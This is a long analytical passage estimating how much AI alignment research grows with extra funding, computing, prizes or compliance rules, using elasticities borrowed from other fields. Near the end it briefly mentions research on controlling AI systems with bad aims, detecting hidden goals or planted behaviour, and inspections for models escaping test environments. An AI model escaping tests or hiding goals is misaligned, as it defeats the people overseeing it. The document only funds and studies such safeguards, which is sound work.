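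Even where safety research can use computing well, it has to compete with capability research and customers for that computing. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that gives 50 percent of its computing to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. He assumes that the pace of capability research rises with the square root of its computing. Moving 5 percentage points from capability to safety would then double safety computing and slow capability research by about 5 percent at first, because √(45/50) ≈ 0.95. Taking the same amount from customers instead would not slow capability research.

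The split and the square root are assumptions, but the example shows why the source of the computing matters for redirection. A foundation that rents computers for an outside group adds safety research without taking anything directly from capability research. But Gan notes that safety research is hard to tell from capability research.

### The effect on the estimate

Automation lets the same budget produce more research, which raises baseline growth. It may also raise the elasticity, because funders can spend extra money on computing when no more researchers are available.

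The second effect depends on how much of the budget can usefully go on computing. If people and computing combine in the standard way economists assume, with a constant share c of the budget going on computing, then

elasticity = (1 − c) × response of researcher-years + c × response of computing

Suppose 1 percent more money for people buys 0.45 percent more researcher-years, and 1 percent more money for computing buys 0.9 percent more useful computing. The elasticity is then about 0.50 if computing takes 10 percent of the budget and 0.68 if it takes half. The 0.9 is invented and may be too high. If it is replaced with 0.5, the exponent Gan assumes for capability research, the elasticity is about 0.48 even when computing takes half the budget.

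The evidence gives little reason to change the middle value of 0.45 for open-ended alignment research. A value near 0.7, the top of the range for direct funding, is more plausible for tasks that a computer can score, if researchers can get enough computing power.

Capability research benefits too, so alignment research may not catch up even if its elasticity is higher. The elasticities in the table are illustrative. The assumed funding increases, 3-fold for alignment and 2.2-fold for capability research, roughly match how fast safety giving and total AI investment were growing in 2026.

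| Alignment elasticity | Capability elasticity | Growth in alignment research | Growth in capability research | Change in alignment relative to capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.73-fold | 1.48-fold | +17% |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.16-fold | 1.74-fold | +24% |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.73-fold | 1.74-fold | None |

If automation raises both elasticities equally, alignment research grows faster than capability research, but only because its funding is growing faster. If automation raises only the elasticity of capability research, alignment research still grows by 73 percent, but its position relative to capability research doesn't improve. That position also doesn't improve if AI doubles what every researcher produces.

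## How wrong can an elasticity be when it is moved to another field?

An elasticity borrowed from another field can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. The planning ranges for grants, markets and prices mostly reflect uncertainty within medicine, energy and defence, where economists measured the responses. Applying them to AI adds transfer error, the gap between the effect predicted from a borrowed elasticity and the actual effect. Nobody can measure that gap for AI safety yet, but economists have measured similar gaps in other fields.

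### One framework, three fields

The closest thing to a test across technologies comes from Acemoglu, who fitted the same basic equation to data from three earlier studies, on automation, medicine and cars. For two competing technologies the equation is

ln(new ratio / stock ratio) = constant − ρ × ln(stock ratio) + χ × ln(cause) + λ × change in ln(cause)

The new ratio compares this period's inventions in one technology with those in the other. The stock ratio does the same for all past inventions, giving older ones less weight. In the long run, the cause stops changing and new inventions arrive in the same proportion as the stock. The left side is then constant, so a 1 percent rise in the cause shifts the stock ratio by χ/ρ percent. For automation this is 0.87/0.77, which is 1.14 when calculated from the unrounded values.

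In automation, the cause is workforce ageing in 66 countries, which leaves companies with fewer manual workers and makes robots more attractive. In medicine, it is the burden of each of 279 diseases, measured in years of healthy life lost. In cars, it is the fuel price that each of 3,412 companies faced.

| Field | Cause | Measure of research | Long-run response, five-year data | Ten-year data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
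| Automation | Ageing | Automation patents relative to other patents | 1.14 | 1.52 |
| Medicine | Disease burden | Articles on a disease | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Cars | Fuel price | Dirty patents relative to clean ones | −1.89 | −1.23 |

Ignoring the sign, the largest response is 17 times the smallest in the five-year data and 11 times in the ten-year data. Cars have a larger response than automation in the five-year data but a smaller one in the ten-year data. The difference between the two could be due to chance, because their 95 percent ranges overlap: roughly 0.3 to 1.9 for automation and 1.2 to 2.6 for cars, holding ρ fixed. Medicine is clearly lower than both.

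The published lecture is inconsistent about the direction of the car result. According to the text, the minus sign means that higher fuel prices reduced clean patents. The note below the results defines the measure as dirty patents relative to clean ones, so the minus sign would mean that research moved away from dirty technology. An appendix to the April 2023 version of Acemoglu writes the ratio as clean over dirty. The note is almost certainly right, because more expensive fuel makes dirty technology less profitable in the model, and the original study of the same companies found more clean patents and fewer dirty ones when fuel prices rose.

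Much of the seventeenfold spread comes from differences between the three causes rather than from transfer error. A 1 percent rise in the ratio of older to younger workers is a very different change from a 1 percent rise in the burden of malaria or the price of petrol. Fuel prices directly change what drivers will pay for a more efficient engine. But a disease can become more common among people who can't afford treatment, which gives companies little reason to study it. Acemoglu cites evidence that medical research responds to the disease burden of rich countries but not of poor ones.

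The three estimates also measure research differently. The car figure combines a fall in dirty patents with a rise in clean ones. If each contributed half (a split invented for illustration), the response of clean patents alone would be about 0.95. The largest of the three responses would then be the 1.14 for automation, and it would be ten times the smallest, rather than seventeen times.

Estimates also vary within each field, depending on the sample and method. The medical response is 0.34 with American data alone, three times the worldwide figure. Agarwal and Gaule found 0.43 when they compared diseases by deaths weighted by national income, which comes closer to measuring what patients can pay. In automation, the estimates run from 1.09 to 3.43, although the highest ones come from a separate set of companies and measure the effect of wages. The car estimate shrinks from −1.89 to −0.12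 without controls for lasting differences between companies. The estimate with those controls is more believable because it compares each company with itself over time, but this one choice of method changes the result sixteenfold, which is as large as the spread between fields.

The three estimates also allow a crude transfer test, which Acemoglu didn't run. Suppose an economist knew the responses in only two of the fields and used their geometric mean (the square root of their product) to predict the third:

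| Field to predict | Prediction | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | 0.46 | 1.14 | 2.5 times too low |
| Medicine | 1.47 | 0.11 | 13 times too high |
| Cars | 0.35 | 1.89 | 5 times too low |

Using the American figure for medicine shrinks the errors to factors of 1.4, 4.3 and 3.0. Three fields are too few to establish a typical error, and Acemoglu advises "ample caution" about the results for other reasons. But an economist who moves an elasticity to a new field and also changes the cause should expect the result to be off by a factor of several.

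### Errors measured elsewhere

A 1993 order requires American agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their rules using the best information they can reasonably obtain. Agencies seldom have time to survey the people near every lake or river, so they often use estimates from earlier surveys done elsewhere. Economists call this benefit transfer, which Boyle, Parmeter and colleagues define as applying a value estimated in original studies to a new case.

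Researchers can test such a transfer by also running a survey at the new site. If earlier studies suggest that households would pay $30 a year for a cleaner lake, and a survey at the lake itself finds $50, the borrowed value is 40 percent too low. *What can we learn from benefit transfer errors?* (Kaul, Boyle and colleagues, 2013) collected 1,071 errors of this kind from 31 studies. The median error, ignoring direction, was 39 percent, which is a factor of 1.39 if the borrowed value is too high and 1.64 if it is too low.

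A median gives little information about the worst cases. Rosenberger and Stanley (2006), in *Measurement, generalization, and publication*, report errors from a few percent to more than 100 percent. Part of each error comes from the new survey, which is also only an estimate.

Kaul and colleagues found that analysts made more accurate predictions when they transferred a formula instead of a single value. With a formula, they can adjust for local incomes, for example, before predicting what people at the new site would pay. The formula for total defence research spending has the same advantage, since an analyst can enter AI safety's own mix of public and private funding.

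The errors for AI are probably larger than these environmental ones. According to the Inter-American Development Bank, the environmental studies were mostly American and European and covered topics such as recreation, land preservation and water quality. It is much easier to apply a value estimated for one lake to another lake than to apply an elasticity estimated for biologists to AI researchers.

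The evidence from development economics is less encouraging. Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, studied how well evaluations of aid programmes predict one another, using 15,024 estimates from 635 papers on 20 types of programme, such as school meals, deworming and small loans. According to a summary of the results in *Generalisability*, an online text on trial design, someone who used one study to predict whether a similar programme elsewhere would help or harm would be right 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. The predicted size of the effect would typically be wrong by about 249 percent, so a programme expected to raise school attendance by 4 points might miss that prediction by 10.

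The figures depend on the data and the measure. In earlier slides, Vivalt (2019) reported that predictions got the direction right 67 percent of the time and had a typical error of 2.15 times the average effect. The World Economic Forum (2014) published an early version in which the median gap between a study and the average for its group was just under 50 percent, and the mean gap was about 80 percent. The later measure squares the errors before averaging them, so a few very bad predictions count heavily. Many aid programmes also have average effects close to zero, which makes percentage errors look large. Elasticities of research to funding are usually well above zero, so the 249 percent figure is probably too pessimistic for them.

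Some programmes were much easier to predict than others. Results for bed nets and malaria, or for school enrolment when families are paid to send their children, pointed the same way at least 90 percent of the time. Predictions for small loans and financial literacy lessons were barely better than chance. One likely reason is that bed nets work much the same way everywhere, while the value of a loan depends on local businesses, interest rates and what else people can borrow. Research funding looks more like a loan in this respect, because its effect depends on who is available to hire and what other funders are doing.

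Larger studies wouldn't remove most of these differences. In Vivalt's slides, sampling error accounts for only 9 percent of the variation in results, so most of the variation comes from differences between programmes, places and study methods.

### Where the errors come from

**Selective publication.** Journals and authors prefer clear results, so published effects tend to be too large. In a comparison quoted in *Generalisability*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) looked at "nudges", small changes such as a reworded letter that encourage people to act. Nudges reported in academic journals raised the share of people who acted by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in 126 trials by two American organisations that run nudges for governments. Selective publication, made worse by small trials, explained about 70 percent of the gap. Correcting for it would lower the journal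 average to about 3.6 points.

This problem is worst for imprecise estimates. The main medical estimate is 2.7 extra patents per $10 million, with a standard error of 1.37. With an error that large, an estimate is statistically significant by the usual standard only if it is about 2.7 or higher. If the true effect were 1.5 and journals printed only significant results, every printed estimate would be at least 79 percent too high. This is a reason to treat 0.44 as more likely too high than too low, though it doesn't show that the medical estimate is exaggerated.

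**Some effects hold only for the people studied.** The estimates for medical and energy grants come from applications near the cut-off for funding, so a funder can't infer from them what happens to the hundredth new team in a field that previously had twenty. Who runs a programme also matters. In Vivalt's data, programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after allowing for sample size. Larger studies also found smaller effects. A small AI grant programme with careful reviewers could therefore work better than a national programme that copies it.

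**Patents as a measure.** Most alignment research never becomes a patent, so a patent elasticity needs a conversion:

elasticity of useful alignment results = elasticity of patents × percentage change in useful results for each 1 percent change in patents

Nobody has measured the last term, and it may mean little for alignment, where so few patents exist. An analyst therefore has to assume that alignment results respond to money about as strongly as medical patents do. If the true conversion factor is between 0.5 and 1.5, an elasticity of 0.44 for patents could correspond to anything from 0.22 to 0.66 for alignment results. Acemoglu's estimates have the same weakness, because the medical estimate counts articles and the other two count patents.

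**Changes far larger than any in the data.** An elasticity estimated from 10 percent changes says little about a tenfold one. Below, three formulas all start with an elasticity of 0.45, where F is funding divided by its original level:

| Formula for research, relative to its original level | 10 percent more funding | Ten times the funding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 0.45 × (F − 1) | +4.5% | 5.1-fold |
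| F^0.45 | +4.4% | 2.8-fold |
| 1 + 0.45 × ln F | +4.3% | 2.0-fold |

No realistic study could distinguish 4.3 percent from 4.5 percent, yet the three formulas give very different answers for a tenfold increase. Economists usually choose the middle formula because it is convenient, but the choice matters as much as the elasticity itself.

An error in the elasticity also matters more when the change in funding is larger. With 10 percent more funding, elasticities of 0.2 and 0.7 imply 2 percent and 7 percent more research. With ten times the funding, they imply 1.6 and 5.0 times as much research.

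COVID-19 trials rose to 4 to 26 times the number predicted from the elasticity, which shows how inaccurate an elasticity can be outside its usual range. Agarwal and Gaule's January 2021 working paper put the multiple at 7 to 20, before later work widened the range. The elasticity underestimated the response to COVID-19, but it would overestimate the response in alignment research if experienced researchers were scarce. Analysts therefore can't correct for both errors by adjusting the elasticity in one direction.

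### How the errors combine

Uncertainty about an elasticity is easiest to express as a factor. "Uncertain by a factor of 3" means that the true value probably lies between a third of the estimate and three times the estimate. Several such factors usually multiply together in a forecast, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. For independent errors, the squares of the logarithms add up:

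combined factor = exp(√((ln f1)² + (ln f2)²))

Suppose one part of a forecast is uncertain by a factor of 3 and another by a factor of 2. Then

√(1.099² + 0.693²) = √1.687 = 1.299, and exp(1.299) ≈ 3.7

The combined error factor is less than 3 × 2 = 6, because the two errors are unlikely to both be at their worst in the same direction. The rule assumes that an estimate is about as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by that factor, and that both factors have the same confidence level, such as two chances in three.

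The largest uncertainty accounts for most of the total. Removing the factor of 2 would lower the combined factor only from 3.7 to 3, while reducing the factor of 3 to 2 would lower it to 2.7. Adding a third independent uncertainty of a factor of 1.5 would raise the combined factor only from 3.7 to 3.9. Better data on researchers' salaries, for instance, would therefore hardly improve a forecast whose main weakness is that it applies an elasticity from medicine to AI research.

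Errors that tend to occur together need an extra term, in which r is the correlation between them:

combined factor = exp(√((ln f1)² + (ln f2)² + 2 × r × ln f1 × ln f2))

| Correlation between the two errors | Combined factor |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.6 |
| 0 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 6.0 |

In alignment, there is a real risk that errors in the estimated number of researchers and in the estimated results per researcher are positively correlated. If good researchers are scarcer than a funder expects, extra money hires fewer people, and they are less experienced and produce fewer useful results each. A forecast that multiplies the two estimates would then be too high on both counts. The errors could also be negatively correlated, since a funder who has to pay more than expected may hire fewer people but better ones.

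Averaging several studies also helps less when their errors are correlated. Suppose four studies are each uncertain by a factor of 2. If their errors are independent, their average is uncertain by a factor of only 1.4. If they also share a flaw, such as relying on patents, that could put them all off by a factor of 1.5, the average is uncertain by a factor of 1.7. Adding more studies with the same flaw cannot reduce the uncertainty below a factor of 1.5.

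An error in an elasticity can partly cancel when two fields share it and the question is about their ratio, because an elasticity that is too high exaggerates growth in both. In the earlier example, funding grows 3-fold for alignment and 2.2-fold for capability research. If both have the same unknown elasticity, somewhere between 0.2 and 0.7, alignment research grows by 25 to 116 percent, but its gain relative to capability research is only 6 to 24 percent.

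The same rule can widen the planning range for direct funding to allow for the move to AI. The range of 0.2 to 0.7 has roughly two chances in three of containing the true value for medicine, and is equivalent to a factor of 1.9 either side of 0.37. A further factor of 2 for the transfer seems a reasonable guess when the cause stays the same, as with grants in both fields. That is more than the typical error in environmental transfers, and less than most of the errors in the three-field test, where the causes differed. Combining the two factors by this rule gives a factor of 2.5, or a range of about 0.15 to 0.95. Doubling the money would then produce 11 to 93 percent more research, compared with 15 to 62 percent before the transfer.

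### Whether to transfer at all

Some economists think such ranges are still much better than nothing. In the interview *Eva Vivalt's research suggests social science findings don't generalize* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Vivalt was sceptical of most explanations for why a programme works in one place and fails in another, and said it was very hard to learn from other settings. She then asked, "But, what's the alternative?" Funders have to decide how much to spend whether or not they have good evidence. Those who reject a borrowed elasticity usually still assume one without saying so. A funder who doubles a budget in order to double the research is assuming an elasticity of 1, which is above even the widened range.

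Vivalt's published results also suggest that estimates can be transferred more accurately. Differences between studies became appreciably smaller once she accounted for the studies' characteristics. That supports taking elasticities from fields that resemble AI in the relevant respects, such as who pays and how easily researchers can change topic. But it is easy to find a characteristic that explains past results only by chance. In Vivalt's slides, one characteristic explained about two-thirds of the variation in deworming's effect on children's weight, but it was the best of several tested on only nine studies.

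Sceptics reply that a borrowed number can be worse than weak local evidence. Pritchett (2023), in *"Rely (only) on the Rigorous Evidence" is Bad Advice*, uses the example of a tailor making trousers. Suppose men exaggerate their height by an inch or two, but their true heights typically differ from the average by about three inches. A tailor who gives everyone trousers for the average man will make larger errors than one who believes what each man says. The best approach may be to ask each man his height and subtract the usual exaggeration.

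Pritchett then tested the three approaches on the wages of workers with little schooling who move to the United States from 42 countries. On average, they earn 4.87 times as much as they would at home, but the estimates range from 1.67 for Morocco to 16.37 for Yemen. He also tested the approaches on the gain in mathematics scores from attending private school, using 29 sets of estimates from developing countries.

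| Method of prediction | Typical error, wage gain (multiple of home wage) | Typical error, private schools (standard deviations of test scores) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of careful estimates for all countries | 3.26 | 0.24 |
| Each country's own biased estimate | 1.70 | 0.18 |
| Each country's own estimate minus the average bias | 1.48 | 0.10 |

The careful average did worst in both cases, but the method of comparison favours local evidence. Pritchett had no experiments in most of these countries, so he calculated the "true" effect by adjusting each country's own biased estimate, and the two were therefore probably close. Without Morocco, the biased local estimates for private schools also do slightly worse than the average. Pritchett is still right that local evidence is the better guide when effects differ greatly between places and the local bias is modest.

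The local evidence for AI safety is very weak. It is the ratio of recent growth in technical staff to recent growth in foundation giving, which is 0.46. Pritchett's third method would subtract a typical bias from that ratio. In medicine, the less strict estimate was 0.09 higher than the one from funding windfalls, and subtracting that difference would lower the AI figure to 0.37. But one field is a poor basis for a typical bias, and the AI figure has no controls, so its bias could be much larger. The adjusted figure falls well inside the borrowed range, which is reassuring but could easily be luck.

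Other sceptics object to averaging unlike things. The research-methods blog Data Colada argues that averaging can be informative when the studies used identical treatments and measures, and that its criticism of averaging applies most strongly when they didn't. The average size of Acemoglu's three responses is 1.05, which looks plausible as an elasticity but doesn't describe how any kind of research responds to anything. A forum post, *Do Prof Eva Vivalt's results show 'evidence-based' development isn't all it's cut out to be?*, suggests relying more on everyday experience and close knowledge of a particular organisation when published studies transfer badly, though it adds that everyday experience may not transfer well either. A grantmaker who knows alignment groups well may predict the effect of the next $1 million better than any elasticity, but has no more experience of a tenfold increase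 than anyone else.

The two sides are easier to reconcile than they sound, because an analyst can weight each source by its precision. Vivalt's slides use a standard formula for this, which in logarithms becomes

ln(combined estimate) = (w1 × ln(local estimate) + w2 × ln(borrowed estimate)) / (w1 + w2)

where each weight w is 1/(ln f)², and f is the factor by which that estimate is uncertain. Suppose a future study of alignment grants finds an elasticity of 0.8, uncertain by a factor of 2, while the borrowed estimate is 0.37, uncertain by a factor of 2.5. The local study gets 64 percent of the weight, and the combined estimate is 0.61, with a range of about 0.35 to 1.07. Pritchett objects that the weights in such mixtures are not themselves rigorous. That is a fair criticism here, because the factor of 2 for the transfer is a guess. But even if the borrowed estimate were uncertain by a factor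 of 4, it would still get a fifth of the weight, and one moderately good study of AI grants would count for more than everything economists have learned from medicine.

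## What growth in alignment and defensive research do the numbers imply?

If funders doubled the money for alignment research over two years, on top of its existing growth, the field would probably do about 13 percent more research by the end of the second year than it otherwise would. A plausible range is 3 to 38 percent. Measured by the number of technical staff, research would grow about 29 percent a year instead of 21 percent. A prize of the size now on offer, or an ordinary compliance rule, would add much less in the same period.

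### Earlier numerical attempts

No published model applies a measured elasticity from energy, medicine or defence to AI safety. Existing models calculate how much society should spend or when a funder should spend it, based on assumptions about how well the spending works.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, weighs the cost of reducing the risk against the value of the lives at stake. In his model, spending x changes the risk of extinction as follows:

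risk = (1 − φ) × δ0 + φ × δ0 × e^(−αx)

Here δ0 is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that spending could remove, and α is how well spending works. In the main case, the risk is 1 percent, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, even with no weight on future generations.

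The best share of GDP to spend depends heavily on how effective the spending is assumed to be. If spending can remove only 20 percent of the risk, the best share falls to 5.9 percent. Jones also ran 10 million combinations of inputs. The best share averaged 8.1 percent, but it was zero in a third of the combinations because the risk was small or spending hardly reduced it.

The formula also poorly estimates the effect of the next billion dollars. Foundations expected to give up to $1.8 billion to AI safety in 2026, about 0.006 percent of American GDP. Under the formula, doubling that spending would cut the risk by only about 0.02 percent of its value, because the first dollar and the billionth have almost the same tiny effect. But a young research field more often benefits most from its earliest funding.

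Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find a very large willingness to pay. Even at the low end of AI experts' risk estimates, a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10 percent of consumption each year to avoid the risk. This figure measures the value of a solution, not how much research the money would buy.

Gan comes closer to research itself, though for computing power rather than money. He assumes that half of what a company learns about safety needs no dedicated computing, and that the other half rises with the square root of safety computing:

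safety learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety computing / original safety computing)

Doubling safety computing therefore raises learning by 21 percent, which implies an elasticity of 0.27. Gan chose the overall pace of learning to match a forecasting group's judgement that a one-year pause would cut the chance of losing control of AI from 75 to 40 percent. He finds that extra safety computing, mostly used early, could cut that chance from 75 to 51 percent, but this result depends on the same judgement.

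The nearest thing to an estimate of how alignment research responds to funding is in a planning tool that two researchers built for AI safety funders in 2022. They guessed an elasticity of 0.3, with a 90 percent range of 0.1 to 0.6. At 0.3, doubling a year's spending adds 23 percent to the research it produces. Their range overlaps the one from medicine and defence, but because theirs is a guess, the overlap doesn't confirm that the range from those fields applies to alignment research.

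An economist who reviewed the tool found mistakes large enough to make its numerical results unreliable. For example, the value of saving money for a last-minute effort depended on whether the user entered dollars or millions of dollars. He also objected that the tool treats all safety funders as one. A funder who controls only part of the budget has to consider how the others will react.

### Doubling the money

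The simplest estimate combines baseline growth b with the effect of extra funding. If funding ends up at twice its trend after two years, then

annual growth = (1 + b) × 2^(e/2) − 1

where e is the elasticity. The exponent is e/2 because the effect builds up over two years. The table uses 21 percent baseline growth and the 620 technical staff counted in 2025.

| Elasticity | Annual growth | Technical staff after two years |
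|---|---|---|
| No extra funding | 21% | 908 |
| 0.1 | 25% | 973 |
| 0.5 | 44% | 1,284 |
| 1 | 71% | 1,815 |

"Twice its trend" is a demanding condition, because the baseline already includes the effect of past funding growth. The main foundations' giving rose 4.8-fold between 2022 and 2025, or 69 percent a year. With an elasticity of 0.45, that alone would raise research by 26 percent a year, and technical staff grew by about 27 percent a year over the same period. Much of the baseline growth might therefore disappear if funding stopped growing. The match isn't independent evidence for 0.45, since the same two growth rates imply an elasticity of 0.46.

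Doubling safety funding in two years would be a slowdown, because it means growth of 41 percent a year, well below the recent 69 percent. At an elasticity of 0.45, and with nothing else driving growth, research would then grow by 17 percent a year.

Funders may have come close to doubling their giving relative to the trend in 2026. Expected giving rose to between 2.7 and 3.3 times its 2025 level. The trend would have brought it to 1.7 times, so it was 1.6 to 1.9 times the trend. At an elasticity of 0.45, that eventually produces 24 to 35 percent more research than the trend would have. The increase will take time because many of the commitments cover several years. Coefficient Giving, for instance, recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may have bad aims, and $68 million over three years for the research group Epoch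 AI.

### Doubling one funder

Doubling one funder's budget is not the same as doubling the field's. If the funder pays a share s of the total and nobody else changes their spending, research rises by a factor of

(1 + s)^e

If a funder that provides a third of the field's money doubled its spending, total funding would rise by a third. With an elasticity of 0.5, that would produce about 15 percent more research, since (4/3)^0.5 ≈ 1.15. Doubling the whole field's funding would produce about 41 percent more.

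Coefficient Giving is the only funder large enough that doubling its giving would add much research. It accounts for about 54 percent of the foundation money that the *AI safety funder bulletin* expects for 2026. Its 2025 commitments were between a third and 60 percent of all recorded spending, including that of companies and governments. The lower figure applies if company safety teams are much bigger than the headcount shows. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $64 million in 2026 is about 3.5 percent of expected foundation giving, and doubling it would add less than 2 percent to research at the same elasticity.

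Other funders may also give less in response. If a funder that provides a third of the field's money doubles its giving, and the others withdraw 30 cents for every new dollar, the field's money rises by 23 percent instead of 33, and research by 11 percent instead of 15. Other funders could instead give more, by following a funder they trust into a new area.

### Additionality and delay

A more realistic estimate allows for money that would have arrived anyway and for research that hasn't happened yet. If funding doubles relative to its trend, then

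extra research after two years = d × ((1 + a)^e − 1)

where a is the share of the extra money that really adds to the field, and d is the share of the eventual response that appears within two years.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity (e) | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Additional share of the money (a) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Share of the response within two years (d) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

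The low and high elasticities are those for direct funding, with the range widened to apply to AI. The low value for delay comes from research tax credits, where about a quarter of the long-run response appeared by the second year. The middle value for delay is higher because alignment researchers usually need less equipment and fewer approvals than drug or aircraft researchers, but it is a guess. All three values for additionality are also guesses.

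Additionality is easy to count twice, because the medical elasticity already reflects any research that drug companies dropped in response to public grants. So *a* mainly allows for other funders giving less and researchers relabeling existing work as alignment to get a grant. If AI companies cut their own safety research more than drug companies cut theirs, *a* should be lower.

The middle inputs give 0.5 × (1.7^0.45 − 1) = 0.135, or 13 percent more research after two years, and eventually 27 percent more. The two-year increase is 1 percent if every input is at its low value and 67 percent if every input is at its high value. The three inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, so adding the squared logarithms of the errors gives a more useful range of 3 to 38 percent. That is 28 to 342 people on top of the 908 expected anyway, with a middle estimate of about 120.

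The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their middle values.

| Input and its range | Extra research after two years | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity, 0.15 to 0.95 | 4 to 33% | 23 to 39% |
| Share of the response within two years, 0.25 to 0.8 | 7 to 22% | 25 to 33% |
| Additional share of the money, 0.4 to 0.9 | 8 to 17% | 26 to 31% |
| Baseline growth, 20 to 40% | 13% | 28 to 49% |

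The amount of research the money adds depends most on the elasticity. The highest elasticity value gives eight times as much extra research as the lowest, while the range of values for delay changes the result by a factor of three and the range for additionality by a factor of two. A funder who could pay for only one new study should choose one that directly measures the elasticity of alignment research.

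The baseline, however, affects the field's growth rate more than the elasticity does. Raising the baseline from 20 percent, which suits dedicated staff, to 40 percent, which suits the wider literature, adds 21 percentage points to annual growth. Raising the elasticity from its lowest to its highest value adds 16 points. If alignment research grows by 45 percent in a year, that could reflect either a strong response to funding on a low baseline or a weak response on a high one.

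### From more research to a larger share

The effect on the direction of AI research is easiest to calculate with the ratio of safety papers to other papers, which was 8.3 to 91.7 at the main machine-learning conferences in 2026. Multiplying the number of safety papers by 1.41, the effect of doubled funding at an elasticity of 0.5, has these results:

| Growth in other papers | Safety share afterwards |
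|---|---|
| None | 11.3% |
| 20% | 9.6% |
| 41% | 8.3% |

If safety papers and other papers both grow by 41 percent, safety's share of all papers doesn't change. If safety research grows by 13 percent, the middle estimate, and the number of other papers stays the same, the share rises only to 9.3 percent.

The share was rising quickly without this intervention, and if it rose again by the same proportion as in 2026, it would reach 11.4 percent. Doubling the money at an elasticity of 0.5 would therefore raise the share about as much as one more year of the recent trend.

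Even this estimate may overstate the effect of funding, since only about 16 percent of the 2026 safety papers had a known tie to a safety organisation or funder. If extra money increased only those papers by 41 percent, the total number of safety papers would rise by 6.5 percent and the share would rise to 8.8 percent. The true effect is probably somewhere between the two estimates, because funded researchers publish tools and ideas that bring in other researchers.

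### A prize

The estimate for an alignment prize starts from research per dollar instead of an elasticity. Suppose a foundation offers $20 million for a method that finds hidden goals in a model, and a researcher-year costs $500,000.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending per dollar of prize | $0.06 | $0.50 | $2.00 |
| Researcher-years that this would pay for | 2 | 20 | 80 |
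| After additionality and delay | 0.2 | 7 | 58 |

The low value is the six cents of research that each extra dollar of vaccine sales produced. The middle value assumes that teams keep entering until their expected winnings just cover their costs. Their total spending then equals the prize multiplied by the chance that anybody wins it, which is assumed to be one half. The high value is a guess, far below the $10 per dollar that the spaceflight prize drew.

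The listed field will do about 1,500 researcher-years of work over the same two years, so the prize adds roughly half a percent in the middle case and only about 4 percent in the high case. It could still be worth the money if the method is valuable.

A contest can look far better in other calculations. In one set of cost-effectiveness models for AI safety programmes, a $65,000 contest on detecting planted behaviour in AI models produces 26 research years at $2,500 each, adjusted to give more weight to abler researchers and more relevant topics. By the same measure, a $9 million student programme costs about $209,000 per research year and a $5,200 conference social event costs $35 per research year. This 6,000-fold difference reflects the models' assumptions about participants' careers more than how far conference social events could be expanded.

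The largest current prize in AI safety is for inspections rather than research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced $5 million to $20 million for starting independently supervised inspections between rival AI developers, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. The inspections would look for dangers such as a model escaping its test environment before release. Very few companies can win, and whether they take part will depend more on their lawyers and rivals than on how many researchers the money could hire.

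At the other end of the scale, the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction, had paid $75,000 in prizes for existing work by the end of September 2026. Prizes for finished work can lead to more research only by encouraging people who expect to win a later prize.

### A rule

An ordinary compliance rule changes research slowly. If a law doubled what AI developers spend on audits and safety tests, their safety research would grow by 4 to 7 percent in the first two years, assuming elasticities of 0.05 to 0.1, which already allow for delay. The eventual increase would be 7 to 27 percent.

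The effect on the whole field is smaller because the law covers only part of it. If companies do 40 percent of alignment research (an invented share), a rise of 4 to 7 percent at the companies adds about 1.4 to 2.9 percent to the total. If half of the extra work is existing research under a new name, the real increase is 0.7 to 1.4 percent.

The law would also favour work on known safeguards over exploratory research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory safety research probably gets too little investment, because its costs come early and its benefits spread to competitors. A company that must pass an audit next year has a reason to improve a known safeguard, but little reason to fund a new theory that its rivals can use for free.

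A rule setting a minimum share of computing for safety could do more. Gan reports that safety used about 6 percent of Anthropic's research computing in one week of 2026. Raising that to 12 percent would increase safety learning by 21 percent in his formula. If the extra computing comes from capability research, that research's share falls from 94 to 88 percent, which slows it by about 3 percent under the same square-root assumption. Safety learning then rises by 25 percent relative to capability research.

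The estimate that doubling the computing raises safety learning by 21 percent assumes that half of that learning needs no dedicated computing. If 80 percent needs none, doubling adds only 8 percent, and if all learning depends on it, doubling adds 41 percent. Relabelling would also reduce the gain. If half of the newly required computing goes to work that the company was already doing, safety's real share rises to 9 percent and learning rises by 11 percent.

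Gan cites a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Under his formula, raising safety's share of computing from 6 percent to a third, a 5.6-fold increase, would give 68 percent more safety learning. Nobody has tested the formula over anything like that range, and a company might struggle to find enough good safety experiments to run.

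### Defensive tools

Defensive AI has paying customers, so its growth can be estimated from the elasticity of research to market size. This elasticity implies that doubling the market would increase research by about 32 percent in the long run. The two-year estimate uses a wider range of elasticities, to allow for uncertainty in applying them to AI, and the same additionality and delay as for grants. It gives an increase of 3 to 32 percent, with a central estimate of 12 percent.

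That is almost the same percentage as for doubled grants, but doubling the market costs much more. Suppose customers spend $500 million a year on AI tools that repair software, and the sellers put $100 million of that into research. (These figures are invented.) Doubling the market costs $500 million and eventually adds $32 million of research, or about six cents per dollar. Doubling the research budget with grants costs $100 million and adds research worth about $37 million, nearly six times as much per dollar.

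Buying software compares better with grants if the buyer needs the software anyway. If a health ministry spends $500 million on repair tools but had already planned to spend $400 million of that on ordinary security products, the extra cost is only $100 million, and the research costs almost as little as it would with grants.

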